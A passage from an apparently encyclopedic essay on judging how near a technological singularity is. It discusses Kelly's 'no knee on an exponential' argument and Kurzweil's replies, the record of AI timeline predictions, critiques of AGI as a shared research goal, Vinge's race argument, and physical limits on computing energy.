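*From Grind to Grasp* proposes a more direct test. A system passes one round if it helps build a successor that can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue over a series of systems. To apply the test, a company would have to record the labour and computing used for each improvement, including failed attempts, and find improvements of comparable size in successive generations.

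## Judging nearness on a curve with no special point

A chart of exponential growth shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb at its right-hand edge, so the present looks like the moment when growth speeds up. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog The Technium, that people at any earlier date would have seen the same picture. He concluded that the singularity has always been near and always will be, so calling it near is meaningless.

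### Why an exponential has no knee

Kelly's point about exponentials follows from one line of algebra. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows as e^(rt). Moving s years along the curve gives

e^(r(t + s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt)

Because the factor e^(rs) does not depend on t, the stretch of curve that begins s years later is the original stretch with every height multiplied by the same number. Rescaling the vertical axis to fit makes the two stretches look identical. Any feature of the shape that seemed to mark one date as special would also appear at every other date.

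Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and turns explosive beyond "the knee of the curve". The blogger amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knees, and that the apparent knee always sits near the right edge of the chart. For example, if a quantity doubles every ten years, and one chart of it ends in 2000 and another in 2030, each scaled so that the last value reaches the top, the knee appears shortly before 2000 on the first chart and shortly before 2030 on the second.

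| Year | Height on the chart ending in 2000 | Height on the chart ending in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 25% | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 2000 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 2010 | | 25% |
| 2020 | | 50% |
| 2030 | | 100% |

If a reader sees the knee where the curve reaches an eighth of the chart's height, the knee falls in 1970 on the earlier chart and in 2000 on the later one. Growth therefore seems to begin in 2000 on the later chart, although that year is the highest point on the earlier one.

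In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew one exponential on four vertical scales and found that the knee could be at time 70 on one and at time 7 on another. He pointed out that an S-curve, unlike an exponential, has reference points, its ceiling and midpoint, and tried to locate the knee relative to the ceiling. His results show how much this depends on judgement. He put the knee of world population at 28% of the ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950, but at 8% if it began in the mid-17th century. For transistors he put the knee at about 3% of the ceiling in 2006 and at 12.5% in 2012, because both times he placed it at the present.

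An exponential does have a time scale, as one of amitp's readers noted. The doubling time measures how fast a quantity is growing, but not how close it is to any particular point. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never produces a "wealth explosion" for its owner.

### Drum's longer chart

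Kelly took his most striking example from Kevin Drum, whose Washington Monthly article *The Singularity* (2005) discussed Kurzweil's book. Drum agreed that genuinely intelligent machines were coming. But he objected to Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between major events, which stopped about 30 years before the present. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why, in that case, the singularity was still forty years away.

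Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had made the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

The reason lies in how the chart measures time. A straight line on it, if it falls at the right slope, means that the gap after each event is a fixed fraction k of the number of years T since the event:

gap = kT

The gap therefore shrinks to zero as T approaches zero, and T is zero at the present only because the chart counts years back from the present. If the chart counted back from another date, the gap would shrink to zero at that date instead.

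Kelly's claim about Franklin needs a qualification. Suppose that k is one half and that the rule holds exactly for years counted back from 2005. For an event 10,000 years before 1800, Franklin would find a gap of about 5,100 years. A straight line on his chart requires 5,000, but he would not notice the difference on a logarithmic axis. For an event in 1500, he would find a gap of about 250 years instead of 150, so his line would flatten towards its recent end. It would stay straight only if he listed recent events that later historians left out. He might well have done so, since people remember their own times best, and then Kelly would be right about the chart. To the extent that the acceleration is real, Franklin's chart would have looked different from Kurzweil's.

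In an email that Drum published, Kurzweil replied that it is not valid to extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The time axis runs from 100 years ago to 10, to 1, to a tenth of a year and so on, and never reaches the present, let alone the future. He said a forecaster should put dates on a linear axis, as he had done in a chart of how quickly people adopted television, telephones and other communication technologies. An exponential trend on such a chart can be extended if the forecaster has also shown that it won't level off.

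Kurzweil is right that the line makes a bad forecast. But "last month" does have a place on a logarithmic axis, and the rule gave a wrong answer for it. If the line fails for the recent past, it gives no reason to expect anything in 2045. Kurzweil himself said as much, explaining that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated up to now.

### Kurzweil's reply to Kelly

Kurzweil answered Kelly's essay in May 2006. He accepted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he denied that he was predicting an infinite value. He used "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape. Density is not infinite at that boundary. Kurzweil called seeing past it "difficult rather than impossible", because radiation from the boundary may carry information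 about the inside. He added that people can infer what the inside of a black hole is like and can reason about life after the singularity in the same way.

He then argued that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network doubled three times again, from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one had far greater consequences.

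These replies are not equally good. A black hole's event horizon has a definite position, which depends on the hole's mass, but a limit to prediction on an exponential curve does not. Suppose people cannot imagine life after a thousandfold improvement in technology, and technology doubles every two years. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, so the limit is always about twenty years ahead, whether the year is 1950 or 2050. It moves with the observer, like the horizon at sea, as Kelly said of the singularity.

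The internet example does answer Kelly, because the special level comes from outside the curve. Somewhere between 80,000 and 80 million nodes, a network becomes large enough to matter to most of the world's people. Another of amitp's readers brought up a pond puzzle that works the same way. Water lilies double in area every day and will cover the pond on day 30, so they cover half of it on day 29 and about a thousandth on day 20. Their growth on day 20 doesn't look alarming, but someone who has measured the pond can work out that ten days remain.

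Kurzweil therefore has to specify what level of progress counts as the singularity. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* reasonably calls his definition vague. In 2005 he defined the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life "will be irreversibly transformed", which doesn't specify a level of anything. His calculation for 2045 uses a level, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, but he chose it by judgement.

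A forecaster doesn't need to know the exact level. One who knew only that the internet would start to transform society between 80,000 and 10 million nodes would face a 125-fold range, which is about seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling a year. Fast exponential growth turns large errors about the level into modest errors about the date, as long as the forecaster has chosen the right quantity and growth continues.

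Their exchange about chimpanzees shows why the right level can be hard to find in advance. Kelly doubted that people are intelligent enough to start a chain of ever more intelligent machines. A chimp is far more intelligent than an ant, he wrote, but it can't make a mind smarter than its own. Kurzweil replied that chimps fall just below a threshold, and that a few small genetic changes gave humans the larger brain and the thumb suited to tools that let them create technology. If he is right, a small change had an enormous effect, but we know where the threshold was only because our ancestors crossed it. Kurzweil's forecast assumes that people can locate the next one beforehand.

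### Where the objection doesn't apply

In a 2026 forum discussion titled *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), one reader objected that Kelly had attacked a straw man by assuming exponential growth. The reader wrote that growth rates usually rise over time in mathematical models of a singularity, and that the economy's growth rate has also risen over its long-run history.

The algebra that rules out a knee on an exponential curve does not apply to a hyperbola. On a simple hyperbola, the next doubling always takes half the time left until the value becomes infinite, so an observer can work out the time left from the curve itself. If the next doubling will take five years, ten years remain. Growth has to leave the curve before the value becomes infinite, but the value could still multiply many times first. It is hard to show that growth follows a hyperbola and will keep doing so, and past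 fits have a poor record on this.

An exponential is easy to turn into a hyperbola by accident. In *Appendix L*, Bess takes Kurzweil to mean that technological achievement doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, then in three and a half, and so on. By the fifteenth step, roughly 28 years on, a doubling takes less than eight hours. Bess sees this as a sign that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd, and for that series it does, because the intervals add up to a fixed number of years.

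But intervals of fourteen and seven years are also close to what ordinary exponential growth produces. Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, successive batches of progress, each equal to twenty years at the 2000 rate, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth batch still takes almost a year. The intervals keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so there is no final date.

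Kurzweil's double exponential lies between the two curves. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, so it doesn't look the same from every date. But its growth rate rises along an ordinary exponential, so the algebra applies to the growth rate, and no date stands out as the one when growth became fast.

Someone has to choose what rate of progress counts as too fast, and one possible standard is the length of a human life. Another reader in the forum discussion accepted that an exponential looks the same from every point, but argued that fitting progress on the scale of the industrial revolution into one lifetime would still be a big deal. People don't live faster when technology advances faster, so this standard stays fixed as progress accelerates. To use it, a forecaster needs a measure of progress that can quantify the industrial revolution.

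After Kelly republished his essay on Substack in early 2026, a reader named Michael commented that the argument works for smooth exponentials but misses phase transitions, in which the rules of a system change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Water, for example, turns to ice at 0°C even when its temperature falls at a steady rate. Kelly agreed that he had conflated this kind of change with an intelligence explosion, and wrote that "we could have a phase transition any day now".

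That is a large concession, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to date the transformation from the curve. People can predict ice from a falling temperature only if they already know that water freezes at zero. Kelly also claimed in his original essay that people inside such a transition don't notice it. He imagined cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. If human life can change that gradually, forecasters will have trouble recognising the event even after it has begun.

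### A trilemma about the word

A philosophical trilemma from 2023 goes further than Kelly and rejects the concept of a technological singularity altogether. A believer can use the word literally, use it as a metaphor, or mean nothing by it, and the argument holds that all three options are bad:

- **Literal.** The singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Such points turn up in equations but probably never in nature. A simple formula for water spiralling down a drain gives an infinite speed at the centre, which only means that the formula no longer applies there.
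- **Metaphorical.** The singularity is a deep transformation of human life, and the evidence for it is the record of exponential growth. But the same record also fits a logistic curve that levels off, so the data do not decide between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination.
- **Nonsensical.** Claims about the singularity are then neither true nor false, and researchers should drop the word.

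The metaphorical option matters most here because Kurzweil chose it. The trilemma is right that early data can't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve with a high ceiling. But someone who predicts that technology will reach a certain level doesn't need to know which curve is correct, only that any ceiling is well above that level.

The data don't settle whether growth will level off, so the trilemma's defence appeals to a natural law that all growth is logistic. Such a law, if it exists, would imply that growth stops but not where. The data can't establish a low ceiling any more than they can establish endless growth. Still, the objection is right to require anyone who says that a transformation is likely soon to provide evidence about the ceiling that doesn't come from the curve. Kurzweil offered some by estimating how much computing physics allows.

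The other two options are less of a threat. Growth can be extreme even if an infinite value is impossible. A prediction that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by a given year is meaningful because people can check it. Whether reaching that level would transform human life is harder to check, but it is still a meaningful question.

### Whether predicted dates recede

Kelly's objection about curves suggests a way to test forecasters, which is to check whether their predicted dates move. If a forecaster judges nearness by how steep the curve looks, the event will always seem the same distance ahead, so the predicted date will slip by a year every year. A forecaster who measures the distance to a fixed level will keep the same date as long as progress continues at the expected pace.

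Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 of when AI would match human abilities. They wanted to see whether such AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. They reduced each prediction to a single date and counted the years from when it was made to that date. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

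The division into experts and non-experts was a mistake, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. The share that predicted a date 10 to 25 years away was 54% for people working on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

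The mistake doesn't affect the pooled figure. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were 16 to 25 years ahead. If predictions were spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13% would fall in a window of that length. So the predictions cluster somewhat, which the researchers called weak evidence, but almost two thirds were outside the window.

The clustering also has innocent explanations. Anyone who still expects an event has to give a date in the future, so a field's predicted dates move later as the early ones fail. It can also be rational to keep predicting the same wait. The expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay, for example, is the same however long the atom has already lasted. If AI depended on one unpredictable insight, forecasters might reasonably keep saying "twenty years". But Kurzweil can't use this defence, because he claims to be measuring steady progress towards a level.

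A rival explanation is that people place the event just inside their own lifetimes. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) names this idea after the researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and reported in 1993 that the dates matched the years when the predictors would turn seventy, but she didn't keep the data. Kelly gathered singularity predictions himself and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. This is weak evidence for the explanation because the assumption is so generous.

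Larger datasets of predictions about human-level AI give the idea little support. In the 55 cases where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. The idea also implies that older people should expect AI much sooner than younger people do, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero. It adds that the pattern could still hold for mind-copying or the singularity, since those might save the predictor from death and human-level AI might not.

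In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, forty years away, and in 2024 he gave the same date, by then twenty-one years away. This counts against the charge that he always sees the singularity at the same distance. But if he had chosen the date in the hope of living to see it, it would also have stayed the same, because a person's expected lifespan doesn't change much. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045.

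A better test is whether the date responds to evidence, and Kurzweil does less well on it. The calculation behind 2045 requires the price-performance of computers to double much faster from the early 2030s onwards than it has been doubling. If the date came from that calculation, it should have moved later, unless something else had improved enough to make up the difference.

AI researchers as a group have recently been predicting earlier dates for human-level AI. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042 in the one published in 2026. If researchers always expected it to be the same number of years away, the later survey should have given about 2050. Instead, the expected wait fell from 24 years to about 16, more than the time between the surveys would explain. This suggests that researchers were reacting to what AI could do, though it doesn't show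 that 2042 is right.

Forecasts of narrower achievements can also be checked for accuracy. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which AI experts had estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. According to the article, the experts' median dates were about right overall, although deciding exactly when AI reached a milestone is hard and subjective.

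## Asking whether progress has a shared goal

If people agreed on what technology is progressing towards, forecasters could measure how far away that goal is. Kurzweil's law already depends on some kind of goal, because it describes growth in "order", meaning information that fits a purpose.

### The purpose inside Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, defined information as a sequence of data that means something in a process, as DNA does in an organism. A random sequence carries none, and a regular one such as 010101 carries almost none, because anyone can predict the rest after the first few digits. More information does not always mean more order. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space doubles the data, but Kurzweil saw no deeper order in the longer recording, because by his definition order increases only when information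 fits its purpose better.

The same change in design can therefore raise order for one purpose and lower it for another. Until 2003, Concorde flew passengers from London to New York in about three and a half hours. Today's airliners take about twice as long, but a seat costs far less. Order fell when Concorde retired if we judge it by speed, but it has kept rising if we judge it by cost.

Kurzweil called "defining the problem" the key to evolutionary algorithms, and to biological and technological evolution as well. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that produces many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and varies those to make the next batch. In his example, a program that invests in shares scores its candidates by the money they make. Without a score, it could not tell which ones to keep. But Kurzweil named no purpose for technology as a whole. He came closest when he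 wrote that technology seeks "to improve capabilities", which doesn't specify which capabilities count.

In biology, survival is a measure of success that nobody has to choose, because organisms that fit their surroundings badly leave fewer descendants. But which traits help an organism survive depends on where it lives. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, because eyes use energy and bring no benefit there. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, so survival alone gives no clear reason to rank a human above a bacterium. Survival explains why living things suit their surroundings, but it does not provide a single scale on which order could grow exponentially from the first cells to the present.

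Buyers help judge technology, since products that nobody wants disappear. But buyers want many different things, and their wishes change. This prompts innovation, as Kurzweil noted, but it can also destroy order. Manufacturers had refined photographic film for a century when people switched to digital cameras, and most of that refinement lost its value.

The law is therefore easiest to defend where the purpose has stayed the same. People have wanted cheaper calculation for more than a century, and Kurzweil's best data are about this. To extend the law to all technology, he would need a purpose broad enough to let him add up progress in computers, medicines and aircraft.

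### Destiny, shared aims and competition

Writers on the singularity fill this gap with three different premises, which they often run together.

| Premise | Claim | What its defender would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destiny | History itself moves towards the singularity | A cause that would lead to the same outcome through very different events |
| Shared aim | People, or at least researchers, are working towards the same thing | A description of the aim that they accept and could use to recognise success |
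| Competition | Rivals push technology in one direction, whatever each of them wants | That each step pays whoever takes it, that nobody can stop the race, and that the steps lead to the threshold |

Evidence for one premise gives little support to the others. A race between companies to build better AI doesn't show that the universe has a purpose. Even if the universe did have one, that purpose might not be fulfilled for another million years.

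### Whether history has a direction

According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil traces increasing order from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a future in which intelligence fills the universe. He has called this spread of order the "purpose" of technological change and the singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini call such reasoning teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end it serves.

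Kurzweil's definition of order as fitting a purpose is hard to apply to the first atoms. Nothing was alive when they formed, so the purpose their arrangement fitted could not have been survival. Either atoms are ordered in some other sense, or the universe had a purpose before it contained life. In the first case, the stages from the Big Bang to the singularity no longer belong on a single curve, because they don't share one kind of order. In the second, the argument assumes the destiny that the curve is supposed to show.

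A forecaster can avoid appealing to destiny by calling the transformation likely instead of inevitable. Fisher and Severini give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically possible. He thought both conditions would probably hold but didn't guarantee either.

Fisher and Severini suspect that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* still relies indirectly on teleology. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, but those experts may have taken their expectations from writers such as Kurzweil and Vinge. One survey had a response rate of 31%, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences that its creators had run. These figures are good reasons to doubt that the surveys represented AI researchers in general, but they don't show that the respondents believed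 in destiny. A forecast can also be right regardless of where the forecaster got the idea.

Fisher and Severini's criticism of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is also only partly convincing. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and they object that he makes technology into a giant living out its own fate. But elsewhere in the book he explains the growth by demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Economists can check whether these ordinary causes are still operating.

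The historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that people probably have no fixed destiny, only hard choices. He compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who also saw history as growing towards a set end, as an acorn grows into an oak. Bess argues that someone would have to stand outside history and see all of it to confirm or refute such a story. He adds that humanity came close to nuclear war in October 1962.

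The example of 1962 is his stronger argument. If a few decisions could have ended technological civilisation, its later progress was not inevitable. This counts against the idea that progress is destined, but it does little to weaken a forecast that allows for disasters. Some of Kurzweil's argument can also be tested, including his predictions about the price of computing.

The systems theorist Graeme Snooks made a related charge. In the title of a 2020 chapter, he asked whether the singularity is a scientific concept or "the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism". Historicism here means the belief that history follows laws that make its course predictable. Fisher and Severini report that Snooks found the models of Kurzweil and others too weak to support their conclusions. But Snooks also believes in a long-run pattern. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book that contains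 the chapter, Harper (2020) reports that Snooks used detailed historical evidence to argue that the true trend is exponential, whereas many of the other contributors relied on hyperbolic growth. His objection was to Kurzweil's method, and a stricter critic could accuse him of historicism too.

That stricter critic, the philosopher Karl Popper, argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. New knowledge affects that course, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it. Popper also distinguished prophecy from technological prediction. A typhoon forecast is a prophecy because people can do nothing to prevent the typhoon, while an explanation of how to build a shelter that will survive it is a technological prediction.

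*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between these two kinds. Writers present the singularity as something that people will build, which makes it a matter for technological prediction, but also as something beyond human understanding, which sounds more like prophecy.

Kurzweil has a partial answer to Popper, since he can forecast the price of computing without describing the inventions that will lower it. But Popper also insisted that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The population hyperbola, for example, lasted only until couples began to have fewer children. Kurzweil's forecast is reasonable if he can show that the conditions behind cheaper computing will last. It is then a conditional forecast that doesn't assume progress has a destined end.

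### Competition without a common aim

In 1993 Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, without any agreement to pursue it and even if every government understands the danger and fears it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so in his view a country that bans such advances only makes sure that someone else gets them first. He expected the same pressure to work against safety rules, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous kind.

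A simple game shows how this could work. Two companies each choose to pause or continue their research, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for them.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 3 each. An observer who saw both continue might wrongly conclude that they wanted the same thing.

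The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose that inspectors can detect research and that a treaty imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who continues. If B pauses, A now gets 2 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Pausing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both companies pause. Vinge's premise therefore needs evidence that rivals can hide their work or that nobody can punish them for it.

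The argument also needs evidence that the race leads to the threshold, because competitors pursue whatever is rewarded. Airlines have competed fiercely since 2003, and flights have become cheaper but not faster. Competition in AI could likewise produce cheap systems for narrow tasks. Vinge could reply that there are several ways to reach superhuman intelligence. He listed intelligent computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He thought that much of the work on networks and interfaces was bringing the singularity closer without its developers realising it. If he was right, many people with different aims could reach the threshold by accident. But his argument applies only if a singularity is possible, and competition can't establish that.

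Vinge left some room for choice when he compared the singularity to an avalanche that people can't prevent but can influence by how they set it off. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a race to build AGI helps to cause it. If enough powerful competitors think that someone will build AGI, they will hurry to be first, which may make their prediction come true. A transformation that came about this way would depend on beliefs that people could change.

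### The dispute over AGI as a common aim

The best candidate for a shared aim is AGI, which many AI companies and researchers name as their goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this apparent agreement an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term, assume they mean the same thing, and so avoid discussing what AI research should try to achieve.

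Even a single company can have more than one definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet the charter's definition but earn too little to meet the agreement's because rivals sell similar systems cheaply, or it could earn enough while doing only a few jobs.

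More research may not settle the matter, because definitions of AGI contain judgements about which abilities are worth having. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains this by calling intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

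Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried to show this with a single case. He argues that people use "AGI" to refer to different things. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he judged the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks by several families of definitions.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
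| --- | --- |
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Place on a scale of capabilities | Not supported |
| Profile on psychological tests | Not supported |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not supported |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence on jobs |

Aguilera Briones also included a position that rejects the question on the grounds that AGI is a term without useful content. The exercise is more an illustration than a test, since he chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring himself. But the main point doesn't depend on his scores. A system can be very good at many tasks and still learn new ones slowly, so these definitions measure different quantities and may be met at different dates.

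Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that researchers should improve the definition instead of dropping the goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues credit *Levels of AGI* with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and they accept that a better account of AGI might avoid the problems they describe. They still think researchers should drop the goal. People usually want AGI as a goal because it unites the field, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose benefit to human beings.

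Their argument is mainly about what researchers ought to do, and it is more persuasive on that question than as a reason to expect slow progress. Human benefit would be at least as hard to measure as AGI. Researchers who define AGI differently may also still do much of the same work, because better reasoning and memory would help a system meet most definitions. A vague shared goal may therefore keep research moving in one direction, but forecasters who disagree about what AGI is can't agree on how far away it is.

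The disagreement also matters less at very high levels of capability. A machine that outperformed every person at every mental and physical task, and learned new tasks faster, would meet nearly all the definitions based on what a machine can do. The argument is mostly about less capable systems that meet some definitions but not others.

### Aims that change on the way

Even a goal that everyone shares may not last. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post about Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. His example was copying human minds into computers. He did not claim to know why this might be a foolish aim, but he thought the lack of known objections meant less the further ahead one looked. He accepted that the same doubt applied to quantum computers,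 his own subject.

The history of alchemy supports his view. For centuries, alchemists tried to turn other metals into gold. Physicists can now do it, but only in tiny amounts and at a cost far above the gold's value, and hardly anyone cares. In the meantime, chemists learned what elements are and found much more useful things to make.

Michael Vassar, one of Aaronson's readers, saw a tension in his post, because Aaronson had also guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia of slow work. Vassar could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. If distant goals tend to change, people are unlikely to spend a thousand years approaching the same one. Vassar also argued that not all of Kurzweil's technologies were so remote. He saw nanotechnology, engineering at the scale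 of molecules, as the last stage of precision machining, and wrote that the physicist Richard Feynman had clearly seen its end fifty years earlier.

Aaronson's objection is strongest if the singularity is far away, which is the point in dispute. If Kurzweil is right that it is only a few decades off, researchers have less time to discover that they want something else. Even if they did lose interest in copying minds, they might already have built machines powerful enough to transform human life in another way.

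This question came up earlier in the philosophy of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn questioned the common view that each new theory brings scientists closer to the truth about nature. He compared science to Darwinian evolution, in which species develop from earlier ones without heading for a goal. Kuhn still believed in scientific progress. In a 1969 postscript, he wrote that an outsider could usually tell a later theory from an earlier one by its more accurate predictions and the number of problems it solved.

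In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan argued that nobody had explained what it means for a theory to be closer to the truth, let alone how anyone could tell. Popper had proposed a definition in 1963. Roughly, he counted one theory as closer to the truth than another if it had more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, one false theory can never be closer to the truth than another, even if both are only partly wrong. Laudan proposed judging progress by how well theories solve problems, which doesn't require knowing the truth.

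Kuhn's and Laudan's accounts allow progress, and even accelerating progress, without a goal. Suppose researchers solve 10 important problems in one decade, 20 in the next and 40 in the one after that. They are speeding up, but nobody can tell from these figures how many problems remain. Similarly, Kurzweil could be right that technology is accelerating and still have no basis for calling its destination near.

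The comparison with science is limited because engineers can often specify a target before they reach it. They knew what a transatlantic flight was long before anyone made one, and they can define a computer that performs 10²⁶ calculations per second without building it. Laudan's objection applies to technology only where the target is as unclear as the final truth about nature, as when people pursue "progress" or AGI without defining it.

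### A threshold that nobody needs to want

The strongest reply to all these objections is that a transformation doesn't need to be anyone's goal. Suppose a river stands at 4 metres, is rising by 10 centimetres an hour, and will spill over its banks at 6 metres. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will flood the town in 20 hours. The 6-metre mark matters because the river floods the town at that height, whether or not the townspeople want the flood or agree on the river's purpose.

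A forecaster can define a technological threshold in the same way, by its consequences. Good's intelligence explosion then avoids the objection about goals. Its threshold is the point at which a machine can design better machines than people can, and from there the process may run away whether or not anyone intended it. Vinge's version also avoids the objection, with superhuman intelligence as the threshold and competition in the role of the rain.

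Part of Kurzweil's forecast about computing survives even if people share no aim, because progress can be measured in calculations per second per dollar. But he set the level for 2045 by judgement, so he still needs a reason to think that reaching it would bring about a singularity.

The reply doesn't support the claim that the singularity is humanity's destiny, or a general law of increasing order, because neither specifies a level of progress to watch for. It also doesn't support the claim that AGI is near unless AGI is defined. People who agree that AI is advancing could still make different predictions about AGI if they define it differently.

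The comparison also makes the forecaster's job look easier than it is. Engineers can measure a river bank, and most rivers have flooded before. Nobody has seen machines set off an intelligence explosion, so forecasters have to estimate that threshold from theory or from smaller changes. Forecasts also don't affect rainfall, but they can affect technology, which advances because people keep working on it and paying for it. If a warning about AI persuaded companies or governments to slow down, the transformation could come later than predicted.

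## Fixing an end point and measuring the distance

Forecasters can measure the remaining distance to a ceiling or to a threshold. Physicists have calculated several fairly exact ceilings for computing, but these are a poor guide to where a threshold lies below them.

### How much computing physics allows

Erasing information costs energy. When a computer resets a bit, the smallest unit of information, the record of the bit's earlier value has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that each erased bit produces at least this much heat:

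E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information whenever it outputs 0, because three pairs of inputs produce a 0.

To compare a real chip with this limit, we have to assume how many bits it erases per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that an efficient chip has to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for one operation on four-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits much AI work. If every switch erases one bit, the minimum energy per operation is 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules with 30 switches and a hundred times as much with 3,000.

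NVIDIA lists 3.5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second for its Rubin chip and fits 40,000 of these chips into a 100-megawatt data centre. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the building's other power use, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. A computer operating at Landauer's limit would therefore be between 8,300 and 830,000 times more efficient than the data centre.

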